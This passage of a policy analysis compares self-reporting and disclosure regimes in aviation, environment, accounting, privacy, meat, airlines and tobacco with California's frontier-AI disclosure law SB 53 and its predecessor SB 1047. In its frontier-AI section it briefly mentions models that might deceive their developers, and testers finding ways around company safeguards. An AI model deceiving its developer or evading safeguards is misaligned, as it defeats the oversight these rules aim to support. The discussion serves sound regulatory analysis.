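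This disaster shows how a change in a safety-critical system can get past an agency with expert staff and strong legal powers. It doesn't prove that delegation always fails. It is only one case, the evidence comes from investigations rather than a comparison with other approval systems, and the FAA had also relied on company staff to certify earlier aircraft with very good safety records.

### When self-policing works

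The EPA has tried giving companies a reason to report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, launched in 1995, the agency can reduce or waive the penalty for a violation that a company finds through its own checks. The company must normally report the violation within 21 days, fix it within 60, and take steps to prevent another. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify. The policy is close to the discount for self-reporting that economists recommend on theoretical grounds.

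Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Some violations were paperwork offences, such as failing to label hazardous materials, but others were more serious, such as not installing required pollution controls. Toffel and Short studied whether these facilities then had fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and tank leaks. On average they did, but the improvement was concentrated among facilities that already had clean records, and there was no sign of it among those with a history of violations.

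Facilities report these releases themselves, which weakens the measure. A dishonest company could look cleaner by reporting fewer spills than it had, while a company that started looking harder might find more of them, making its improvement look smaller than it was.

The EPA had not promised fewer inspections in return for reporting, and inspectors disagreed about what a report meant. One told the researchers she would be less suspicious of a facility that came forward, while another thought a facility with one problem probably had others. In practice, regulators cut back inspections at facilities with clean records but not significantly at those with poor ones. That seems sensible, since it frees inspectors to visit the places where self-policing has the least effect.

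Regulators can rely too heavily on self-policing. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that facilities covered by the Clean Air Act were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through. Promises made under an explicit threat of punishment were also less reliable, perhaps because the companies mainly wanted to escape the threat. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. If officials stopped inspecting all the companies that volunteered, those companies might become less likely to keep their promises.

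### Conditions that made reports useful

No single case proves what makes a reporting system work, but the comparisons point to five conditions:

- **Measurable quantities.** King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because companies separately had to report their emissions in pounds. A signed statement that a company was making progress would have told them almost nothing. A description can be enough to fix a single hazard, as with NASA's aviation alerts, but not to judge whether a whole industry is getting safer.
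- **Comparable reports.** The toxic-release register asks factories how their output has changed since the previous year. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that a factory whose output fell by 20 percent might write 0.8, 8 or 80. With answers like these, it is hard to tell whether a factory became cleaner or just produced less.
- **Independent detection.** Facilities under close watch by environmental regulators were more likely to follow through on self-policing. Inspectors also give officials a way to learn about companies that never report anything.
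- **A capable reader with the full picture.** Some FAA staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the people deciding on pilot training did not. At Davis-Besse, inspectors saw warning signs and failed to recognize the danger.
- **A credible reward or penalty.** Pilots get limited immunity for reporting to NASA, and nuclear companies know that the NRC can shut a plant that ignores INPO. Responsible Care had no comparable way to make a company change.

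## Have reporting rules favoured large firms in other industries?

The best-known stories of regulation protecting big business are a poor guide to the effects of disclosure rules because they concern licences, price controls and bans. Those measures can keep a small company out of the market, stop it from undercutting its rivals or take away its product. A duty to report can hurt the company in other ways, by costing it money, exposing its secrets or worrying its customers. Better evidence comes from American accounting rules, which exempt companies below certain sizes, so researchers can compare similar firms just above and below the limits.

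### Accounting rules after Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires publicly traded companies to assess each year the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in their accounts, known as internal controls. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor test these controls and report on them. A company may keep a weak control if it discloses the weakness, so Section 404 is a disclosure rule, but the compulsory audit makes it more expensive than self-reporting alone.

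Companies with a public float (the value of their publicly held shares) below $75 million could delay complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used that threshold as a natural experiment. He found that compliance made companies report their earnings more conservatively but, on balance, lowered the market value of small firms. He also estimated that it raised audit fees by 98 percent. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, calculate that this increase came to about $132,000 a year for a typical company near the threshold.

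The extra cost persisted, although regulators had predicted it would fade. Jenny McCallen and three colleagues compared companies with public floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015, and summarised their research on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies that needed the audit paid 50 percent more in audit fees and had 25 percent higher overheads than those that did not. The difference shrank in 2009 and 2010, then grew again when regulators began to scrutinise auditors' work more closely. The researchers found no sign that the audits made accounts more reliable.

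More recent figures are lower. Congress's audit office, the GAO, studied 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023 (*Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, 2025). Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared. The GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all public companies.

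Researchers disagree about whether an exemption leaves small companies better off. A study by academics at the University of Washington and Georgetown University, reported in Compliance Week, found that exempt companies saved on audit fees but lost more through weaker performance and lower market values. One possible reason is that investors charge more to fund a company whose controls nobody has checked. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* found that small firms that had to comply did not reduce investment relative to other firms.

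The burden was uneven. The table shows median audit fees as a share of revenue for some of the company size groups in *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* (Gates and Leuschner, 2007), a summary of research at RAND.

| Company's market value | All companies, 2003 | Companies filing internal-control reports, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | 0.64% | 1.14% |
| $75–250 million | 0.29% | 0.56% |
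| $250–500 million | 0.18% | 0.40% |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.13% |

In both years, the smallest companies spent about nine times as large a share of their revenue on audit fees as the biggest did. Audits had taken a larger share of small companies' revenue long before the act, and the new rule raised fees by a broadly similar proportion for both groups. Given that difference, the smallest companies' fees rose by 0.5 percent of revenue, compared with 0.06 percent for the biggest.

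Some small companies left the stock market. Gates and Leuschner cite a study that used foreign companies as a comparison and found that American firms worth less than $15 million became 53 percent more likely to go private in the first year after the act. By the second year, the rate was roughly back to normal. These firms were far below the $75 million line, and Congress permanently exempted companies of their size from the audit in 2010, so some may have gone private to avoid an audit they would never have had to undergo. Companies that go private can also keep competing for customers.

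### Staying small on paper

Companies that want to avoid a rule can try to stay just below its threshold. If many do, researchers will find more companies than expected just under the threshold and fewer just over it, a pattern called *bunching*. Ewens and colleagues found bunching at three thresholds in American securities law, but only in the years when each threshold applied.

They used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. A company can reduce its public float by borrowing money instead of issuing shares, but too much debt is expensive. A company slightly over the threshold needs little extra debt to get below it. For a much larger company, complying is cheaper than taking on that much debt. For some company in between, both options cost the same, so the cost of its extra debt equals the cost of complying with the rules.

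| Threshold (public float) | What companies above it must do | Float at which avoidance stops paying | Estimated yearly cost of the rules at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million, from 1992 | Disclose more about their finances and business | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million, from 2002 | Have internal controls audited and file accounts sooner | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million, from 2012, for newly listed companies | Both of the above, plus other accounting duties | $838 million | $710,000 |

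These estimates include costs beyond direct payments, such as managers' time and the disclosure of secrets to competitors. They subtract any benefit to the company, such as cheaper funding, but leave out benefits to everyone else.

Ewens and colleagues also estimated that the combined rules cost a company an amount roughly proportional to its public float raised to the power of 0.42. A company with ten times the float therefore pays about 2.6 times as much, which is almost three-quarters less per dollar of float.

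The combined rules cost the median public company, which has a float of $102 million, about $293,000 a year. Treated as a permanent expense, that has a present value equal to 4.1 percent of its float. The published version, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), raises the figure to 4.3 percent, with a range of 2.1 to 6.3 percent under different assumptions.

Yet there is little sign that the thresholds slowed companies' growth. Companies near a threshold mainly swapped shares for debt and didn't change their operations, and most stayed below it for only a few years. Bunching just below a threshold is good evidence that a rule is costly, but a company can stay below one without reducing its sales.

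The effect on newcomers was small too. In a sample of 21,066 companies funded by venture capital, the average chance of going public in a given year after 2000 was 0.95 percent. Ewens and colleagues estimate that it would have been 1.4 percent without any of the costs they measured. That would have meant about 20 more new listings a year, enough to offset only 22 percent of the fall in yearly listings since the 1990s.

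Removing Sarbanes-Oxley alone would have raised the chance of a company going public only from 0.95 to 0.96 percent. The effect would have been small because about 82 percent of these companies would have been small enough when they went public to be exempt from the audit, the expensive part of the law.

### Europe's data-protection law

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. The law requires companies to tell people how they use personal data, but it also limits the data they may process, often requires people's consent, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Any effect on competition could come from these restrictions as easily as from the disclosure requirement.

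*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, video, visitor statistics and similar services. Throughout 2018, the researchers used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France, and recorded which suppliers each site connected to. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, the average site used 15 percent fewer suppliers. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17 percent.

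By the end of the year, both overall changes had disappeared, but concentration in advertising, which had risen by 25 percent in the first week, was still about 6 percent higher in December. The law may still have had a lasting effect on the number of suppliers, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and might have used even more without it. Regulators fined no websites over these practices until late 2020, so sites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they saw that nobody was enforcing the rules. Stricter enforcement could have made the overall increase in concentration last.

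The big suppliers could gain from this even without lower compliance costs. A website that shares visitors' data with a careless supplier can get into legal trouble, so a cautious manager may feel safer with Google than with an unknown firm. A reporting rule could have a similar effect if customers treated a published filing as a sign of safety. The effect would probably be weaker, since customers don't normally risk a fine by buying from a company that files no reports.

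The evidence on mobile apps is more dramatic but less certain. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the law reduced the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, not counting the value of privacy. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the law made European apps less intrusive.

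Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and probably overestimated the number of exits. Without a comparison group of apps that the law didn't affect, it is hard to separate the law's effect from that of other events in 2018. Google also removes apps from its store for its own reasons, and a large removal around that time would look like an effect of the law. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that large developers gained, because thousands of little-used apps could disappear without popular apps gaining users.

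### Why the smallest firms don't always pay the most

Each of these studies covers one law. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) tried to measure all compliance work at once. They used data on the jobs people do at American businesses and how much of each job consists of following government rules. Between 2002 and 2014, firms spent an average of 1.3 to 3.3 percent of their wage bill on this work.

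In the published version of their paper, Trebbi and colleagues find that the share of the wage bill spent on compliance peaks at firms with around 500 employees, where it is 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms. It is 18 percent higher than at large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. So for every $100 that the smallest firms spend, mid-sized firms with the same wage bill would spend $147 and large firms about $125. If compliance were mainly a fixed cost, the smallest firms would spend the largest share.

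Trebbi and colleagues suggest that three forces produce this pattern. Many rules exempt small firms or are lighter for them, and officials may enforce the rules less strictly against them. A growing firm loses these advantages and its costs jump. Past a certain size, its costs fall relative to its size because the fixed part is spread over more business. The burden is therefore often heaviest for companies that have outgrown their exemptions but are still much smaller than the market leaders. There is a hint of this in the audit fees above, which rose as a share of revenue by 78 percent for the smallest companies and 86 percent for the biggest, but more than doubled for those worth $250 million to $500 million.

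The measure counts employees' pay but not spending on outside lawyers and accountants. That omission may be small, since the researchers say in a brief for the Cato Institute that outside advisers account for only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing, according to industry surveys. The measure would also miss any company that compliance costs discouraged someone from starting. The finding rules out the claim that compliance always takes the biggest share from the smallest firms, but it doesn't prove that regulation is harmless to start-ups.

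### Meatpackers, airlines and cigarettes

Critics of AI regulation more often argue from history. The newsletter Malone News, for example, compares the leading AI companies with the Chicago meatpackers of 1906. Congress had set up federal meat inspection in 1891, after European countries restricted imports of American meat. Armour, Swift and the other big packers supported inspection because it reopened those markets. In 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused a public scandal over filthy plants, and Senator Albert Beveridge proposed stricter inspection at the packers' expense. The packers wanted the Treasury to keep paying, and Congress agreed. They also defeated a requirement to put dates on canned meat.

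The economist Patrick Newman, cited by Malone News, argues that the 1906 meat inspection law extended the costs of federal compliance to the big packers' smaller competitors. Small plants that sold across state lines did have to meet the new standards, but the government paid for the inspectors, so neither large nor small plants were charged a fee. Plants that sold only within their own state were exempt from federal standards until Congress changed the law in 1967. The big packers had dominated the trade before 1906, largely because of refrigerated railway cars and national distribution, and they still dominated it a decade later, so it is hard to know how much the law helped them.

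Historians also disagree about whether the packers wanted the 1906 law. Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that they were a leading example of big business seeking regulation. Others reply that the packers fought Beveridge's bill hard, and gave in only after their sales fell and President Theodore Roosevelt used his investigators' findings to press Congress. Both accounts are partly right, because the packers wanted an official stamp on their meat but did not want to pay for it. Either way, the law was closer to a licence than to a reporting duty, because a plant could not sell meat to another state without that stamp.

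The airlines are a much clearer case of protection. In the 1930s, US airlines bid so aggressively for airmail contracts that some offered to carry the mail at a loss. Their trade association lobbied for a federal agency that would control competition, and Congress created one in 1938. The agency, soon renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided who could fly each interstate route and what they could charge. Existing airlines received their routes automatically. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to become trunk airlines, which flew the main long-distance routes, and approved none of them.

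The board let small regional airlines serve minor routes, but it restricted the unscheduled carriers that sold cheap seats after the Second World War, and many of them closed. It did not control airlines that flew only within California or Texas, and these charged roughly half as much as trunk airlines for similar distances.

Economists and historians dispute who benefited. The trunk airlines could not compete on price, so they competed with more frequent flights and better service, which used up much of the extra revenue. Their profits were often modest. The board also had public aims, such as keeping flights to small cities. But nobody seriously disputes that it kept new trunk airlines out by refusing them permission to fly, an effect that paperwork requirements alone could not have had.

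Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco, while its main competitors, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Philip Morris already sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, and critics nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's internal documents and concluded in 2005 that it hoped regulation would restore its legitimacy and help it in court.

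The 2009 Tobacco Control Act let cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market, while newer ones needed the FDA's clearance. It also limited advertising, which newcomers need more than famous brands do. Johnson and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found limits on cigarette advertising made the market more concentrated. Companies also had to give the FDA lists of their ingredients, but the act's critics rarely claim that this disclosure rule protected Marlboro.

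Philip Morris kept about half the cigarette market for the next decade, so the law may have preserved its lead but did not noticeably extend it. The law also did not stop e-cigarettes from emerging as a substitute. The FDA's rules did not cover them until 2016, and a newcomer, Juul, grew so fast that Philip Morris's parent company paid $12.8 billion for a 35 percent stake in 2018, almost all of which it later lost. Once e-cigarettes needed approval, the FDA rejected the great majority of applications, many of them from small makers, and the first products it authorised belonged to Reynolds. Health campaigners who had negotiated with Philip Morris thought the FDA's powers under the law justified accepting the company's support. Others thought the company had gained respectability while giving up little. The documents help explain why Philip Morris backed the law, but they can't establish whether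 the law made it richer.

### How large an effect to expect

The American securities rules give the best basis for an estimate. Suppose a reporting duty starts at $500 million in annual revenue and costs about $710,000 a year, as much as all the securities requirements that apply at the $700 million threshold. The duty would cost a company just over the revenue line 0.14 percent of its revenue, while a company just under it would pay nothing. Even if the duty cost ten times as much, it would take only 1.4 percent. A duty only to report should cost less than the securities requirements, which include outside audits, unless companies have to run expensive tests they would otherwise have skipped.

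With costs of that size, a few companies near the threshold might arrange to stay below it for a year or two. Start-ups would barely notice, judging by Sarbanes-Oxley's small effect on new listings. Market leaders might gain some customers who prefer a familiar name while the rules are new. The 17 percent rise in concentration after the GDPR probably overestimates the effect of a pure reporting duty, because that law also restricted what companies could do and threatened their customers with fines. A shift of a few percent that fades within a year or so seems more likely. In a market with so few companies, researchers would struggle to distinguish that shift from the effects of a popular new product or a price cut.

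That estimate would be too low if officials could block a product's sale because they were dissatisfied with the company's report. The reporting duty would then work as a licence, and the airlines' history would be a much better guide.

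## Which of these lessons apply to frontier AI?

Frontier AI does not fully meet any of the five conditions that made company reports useful in older industries. Some of the gaps come from the technology itself, but legislators could close the ones that come from how they wrote the rules.

| Condition | Does it hold? | Main reason | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk has an agreed unit | No | Evaluators can measure what a model can do, but not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe | How well ability predicts harm |
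| Readers can compare reports | Mostly not | Each company sets its own danger levels and picks its own tests | Whether Illinois's machine-readable summaries will lead to a common format |
| Outsiders can detect an unreported event | Partly for released models, hardly at all for internal ones | Anyone can test a public model, but the evidence about an internal one stays in the company's logs | How often employees would speak up |
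| The regulator has people who can read the reports | Doubtful | Few AI specialists work for governments, although there are few companies to cover | How many experts the state offices will hire |
| Penalties matter to the company | Fines don't, but commercial losses might | The leaders can easily afford the maximum fine | Whether customers and investors would punish a false filing |

### Measuring and comparing the danger

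A pound of lead from one factory is the same as a pound from another. The closest thing AI has to a common unit is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR estimates it by giving models tasks that people have also done. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours.

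OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks in its own research work that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a time horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such internal data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work. METR's figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so both estimates could be right for the tasks they cover. But a company that had to report its model's time horizon could choose tasks that gave the result it wanted.

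Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That raises the implied growth from about 4.6-fold a year to about 7-fold. Even the new set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

All these figures measure ability. The danger also depends on whether a model tries to deceive its developer and how well the safeguards work, and nobody has a unit that combines all three.

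Companies also grade danger on different scales. Bommasani and colleagues collected examples from early 2025. OpenAI rated its model's risk "Medium" for weapons, hacking and autonomy. Anthropic thought there was a substantial probability that its next model would need what it calls ASL-3 safeguards. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" threshold for help with cyberattacks. An official who read all three statements could not have told which model was the most dangerous.

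This problem is easier to fix. A regulator could make every company run the same test under the same conditions and publish the raw score, even if experts disagreed about which score was dangerous. The regulator would have to replace the test often, because each one soon becomes too easy for new models. New York's office may be able to require such tests because it can add reporting duties by rule.

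### Detection, expertise and penalties

Outsiders can check some of what a company reports about a released model. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that thousands of people are willing to test such models for risks, far more than any company employs. However, many companies' terms of service prohibit this research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only in-house.

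Governments are short of people who can judge the filings. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. A state office may not need many such experts, since California's law covers only about five to eight companies. But a thorough review takes time. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express). At that pace, one team would need 88 weeks to cover eight companies.

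Experts with good access may still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. METR's evaluators wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. An official with a short written summary would have much less evidence to judge from.

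Some government bodies have the skills to test safeguards. British and American AI institutes tested non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. These institutes are separate from the state offices that receive the filings, but Bommasani and colleagues suggest states could draw on federal expertise.

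The fines are tiny by the industry's standards. In October, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use used $23,000 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, the researcher would use $1 million, California's maximum penalty for a violation, in about six weeks.

Lawsuits could matter more. Guha and colleagues report an argument that financial disclosure works partly because shareholders can afford to sue over false statements, and because analysts explain complicated filings to everyone else. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), so its investors may now have a reason to check its published safety claims. But they won't see the confidential summaries it sends to California.

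### Few companies, rare disasters and fast change

The small number of frontier AI companies rules out some of the best methods for checking reports. Norway's environmental agency could tell that self-audits missed violations because it had 534 audits to compare. If California inspected four AI companies and let four others audit themselves, then at the Norwegian rates it would expect to find about two violators in the first group and one in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Anonymity is also weaker in a small industry, because a rival could probably guess which company had a given incident.

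However, a regulator can watch eight companies closely. It could station inspectors at each one, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. The small number of companies is therefore a reason to rely more on inspection than on statistics.

A clean record is less informative when disasters are rare. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe were 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would still be 82 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be 99 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the risk was low.

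Officials could learn much more from near misses. If there were 100 near misses for every catastrophe, officials would expect about 20 near misses in ten years at the higher risk and one at the lower. This is partly why aviation regulators want pilots to report events that hurt nobody. But California's narrow definition of an incident leaves out most near misses, and researchers don't yet know which ones, if any, predict an AI catastrophe.

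AI also changes faster than the industries that most of the evidence on disclosure comes from. An annual report suits a water company because its pipes and treatment plant change slowly. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows what that rate implies for the deadlines in California's law.

| Deadline | Growth in time horizon over that period |
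|---|---|
| 15 days, for most incident reports | 10% |
| Three months, for summaries of internal-use risk | About 1.8 times |
| One year, for review of the safety framework | About 10 times |

Not every ability grows this fast. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In OpenAI's internal figures, its agents completed 23 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 35 percent of tasks twice that long by October. The length of task they could handle at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. Even at that pace, it would more than triple in a year.

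A framework can therefore become outdated well before its annual review. The reports that accompany each release help keep disclosures about public models current, but internal models can change without a report.

### What companies should report about internal use

An AI model can do valuable and dangerous work before the public has access to it, including helping to build its successor, whereas a prototype car that stays off the road can't hurt many people or design the next car. Bommasani and colleagues point to a closer parallel in biosecurity, where rules cover research inside a laboratory whether or not anything leaves it.

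Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that all three were better than any model the public had seen. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that there had been one jump rather than a lasting change in pace. An official who relied on release reports could have made the same mistake.

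California lets companies decide most of what goes in their summaries of the risks from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific list, with four main categories: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has, and who controls access. The list would cover any model that does sensitive work for its developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too.

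They would start with four questions:

- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What share of changes to the system that trains frontier models does a human expert review, and how?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?

Companies would answer every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

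The question about human review is probably the most useful, because the answer is a number that an inspector could check against company records. If the share of changes reviewed by humans fell from 80 to 20 percent between two reports, even an official without much technical expertise would know to ask why. The number could still be misleading, since an engineer can approve a change after barely reading it. Companies would likely answer the other three questions with descriptions, which are harder to compare or verify.

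Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to confirm any of these answers. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That seems too optimistic, since Honda underreported for 11 years. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that a duty to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

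OpenAI also argues that AI companies should be required by law to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up AI development. The figures it has published voluntarily show that a company can report useful numbers about its internal work, but OpenAI itself chose which numbers to include.

### Two readings of the history

Bommasani and colleagues use older industries to argue for an approach they call "trust but verify", in which governments use companies' expertise, require them to share what they know, and have independent experts check it. Tobacco companies publicly promoted doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, yet the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues stress that they are not accusing AI companies of having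 the same motives.

They also argue for acting early. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by 1976, and in 1988 a student's program got out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of machines on the internet within a day. Still, many of the weaknesses survived because the internet's basic design was already set when it became commercial. On this view, AI rules that start now can influence safety practices before companies settle into bad ones.

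The tobacco and energy cases support independent research more clearly than mandatory disclosure. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, the first federal rule required only a one-line warning, after companies had lobbied against anything stronger. In the energy case, academic climate projections matched ExxonMobil's own. Officials had much of the evidence in both cases, so earlier disclosure might have helped, but we can't assume it would have changed the outcome.

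The case for disclosure is stronger for frontier AI because university scientists need a company's permission to study a model that exists only on its servers. They didn't need a company's permission to study smokers or the climate.

The report's success stories involve stronger government powers than those in SB 53. Officials evaluate the safety of pesticides, building codes set the maximum height of a stair, and federal rules require seat belts in new cars. In each case the government decides what is safe enough, whereas SB 53 leaves most of that decision to the company.

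Guha and colleagues are more sceptical. They ask whether a rule fits the harm it is meant to prevent, and whether a government can carry it out. They argue that disclosure works best when readers can understand the information, act on it and verify it. Registration may cover the wrong models. Licensing needs standards that experts haven't agreed on, and could shut out small companies. Audits are expensive, and auditors may lack independence.

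Their evidence includes the US government's attempt to make its own agencies disclose how they use AI. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published a list of their uses. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. The problem with food labels was that regulators gave up random checks. Government auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

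Some of these objections are weaker against SB 53. The law uses numerical thresholds to cover a handful of companies, so officials don't have to decide what counts as AI across hundreds of agencies, and they have far fewer documents to check than food regulators did. But a similar problem of definition could arise when a company decides whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. SB 53 also does poorly on the test of whether readers can act, since officials can't delay a release.

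In 2024, Guha and colleagues argued that chatbots might add little to what people could find about biological weapons on Wikipedia. That argument now looks weak, because Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Guha and colleagues' suggestion that governments inspect the laboratories that make DNA still makes sense, but it no longer looks like a substitute for overseeing the models.

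The two papers share six authors, and both favour reporting systems for harmful events and independent checks on what companies claim. They differ mainly on the risk of starting with an imperfect rule. Bommasani and colleagues worry that the chance to act will pass, while Guha and colleagues worry that a rule nobody can verify will give false reassurance. The concern about false reassurance is stronger for internal models, where independent checks are hardest.

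### Predictions for the AI laws

If the comparison with older industries is sound, these predictions should hold while the laws keep their present form:

1. Most serious problems will first come to light through outside researchers, journalists, employees or voluntary company statements. Several cases in which a mandatory filing gave officials their first warning, and they then got the company to fix the problem, would refute this.
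2. Companies will disclose much less about internal models than about released ones. The prediction fails if, by the end of 2027, at least half of the large frontier developers publish the share of changes to their training systems that human experts review.
3. Leading companies will keep using different danger thresholds unless a regulator imposes a common one. It would be wrong if three of them voluntarily adopted the same test for the same risk, with the same score triggering extra safeguards.
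4. The first penalties will be for missing or late documents, or for false statements and broken promises that someone outside government exposed. A penalty for a false filing that officials discovered through their own checks would be good evidence that the regulator can do more than collect paperwork.

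## How much did AI companies shape the disclosure rules?

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after several leading AI companies opposed it. Many of the letters that companies and trade groups sent to California legislators are public, as are committee analyses of successive drafts, so anyone can compare the industry's requests with the later drafts. A match doesn't prove that a request caused a change, because advocates, academics and the governor's staff were also asking for changes.

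### SB 1047 and Anthropic's list

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety protocol before training began, a way to shut the model down, and an outside auditor. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for repeat offences. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the maximum penalties would be $50 million and then $150 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

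Meta, Google and more than 130 start-up founders wrote to legislators opposing SB 1047, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). OpenAI also opposed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an interview, *SB 1047*, that called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" because large companies with lawyers and lobbyists could shape its definitions. Large companies might have done so later, but in 2024 they were mostly trying to stop the bill.

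In July 2024, Anthropic sent legislators a letter offering support in return for changes (Anthropic, 2024). It proposed that companies write their own safety protocols, with no state rules on the contents. Until a catastrophe happened or was imminent, the state would be able to act only against a company that failed to publish or implement its protocol, or lied about it. Anthropic also wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, no new regulator, and no whistleblower provisions for contractors.

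Wiener amended the bill the next month, dropping the criminal penalties for false statements and the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He said in a statement that the amendments "addressed core concerns from industry leaders" (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024), and he told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that they took Anthropic's concerns into account. These statements are good evidence of influence because they come from the legislator who made the changes. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin also credits talks with academics and open-source developers.

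Anthropic didn't get everything it wanted. The 72-hour deadline stayed, and a smaller board replaced the division. In a second letter that August, Anthropic (2024) still objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It thought the auditing provisions and the powers of the state's Government Operations Agency continued to allow this.

Most of Anthropic's July 2024 proposals reappeared in SB 53. The law gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, creates no dedicated regulator, leaves the content of frameworks largely to companies, and gives contractors no whistleblower protection. But it omits one of Anthropic's main proposals, that a company should share liability if its poor safety protocol contributed to a catastrophe, and that courts should consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. That could have cost Anthropic far more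 than SB 53's fines, so the company was not simply asking for leniency.

### The expert group and the first revenue threshold

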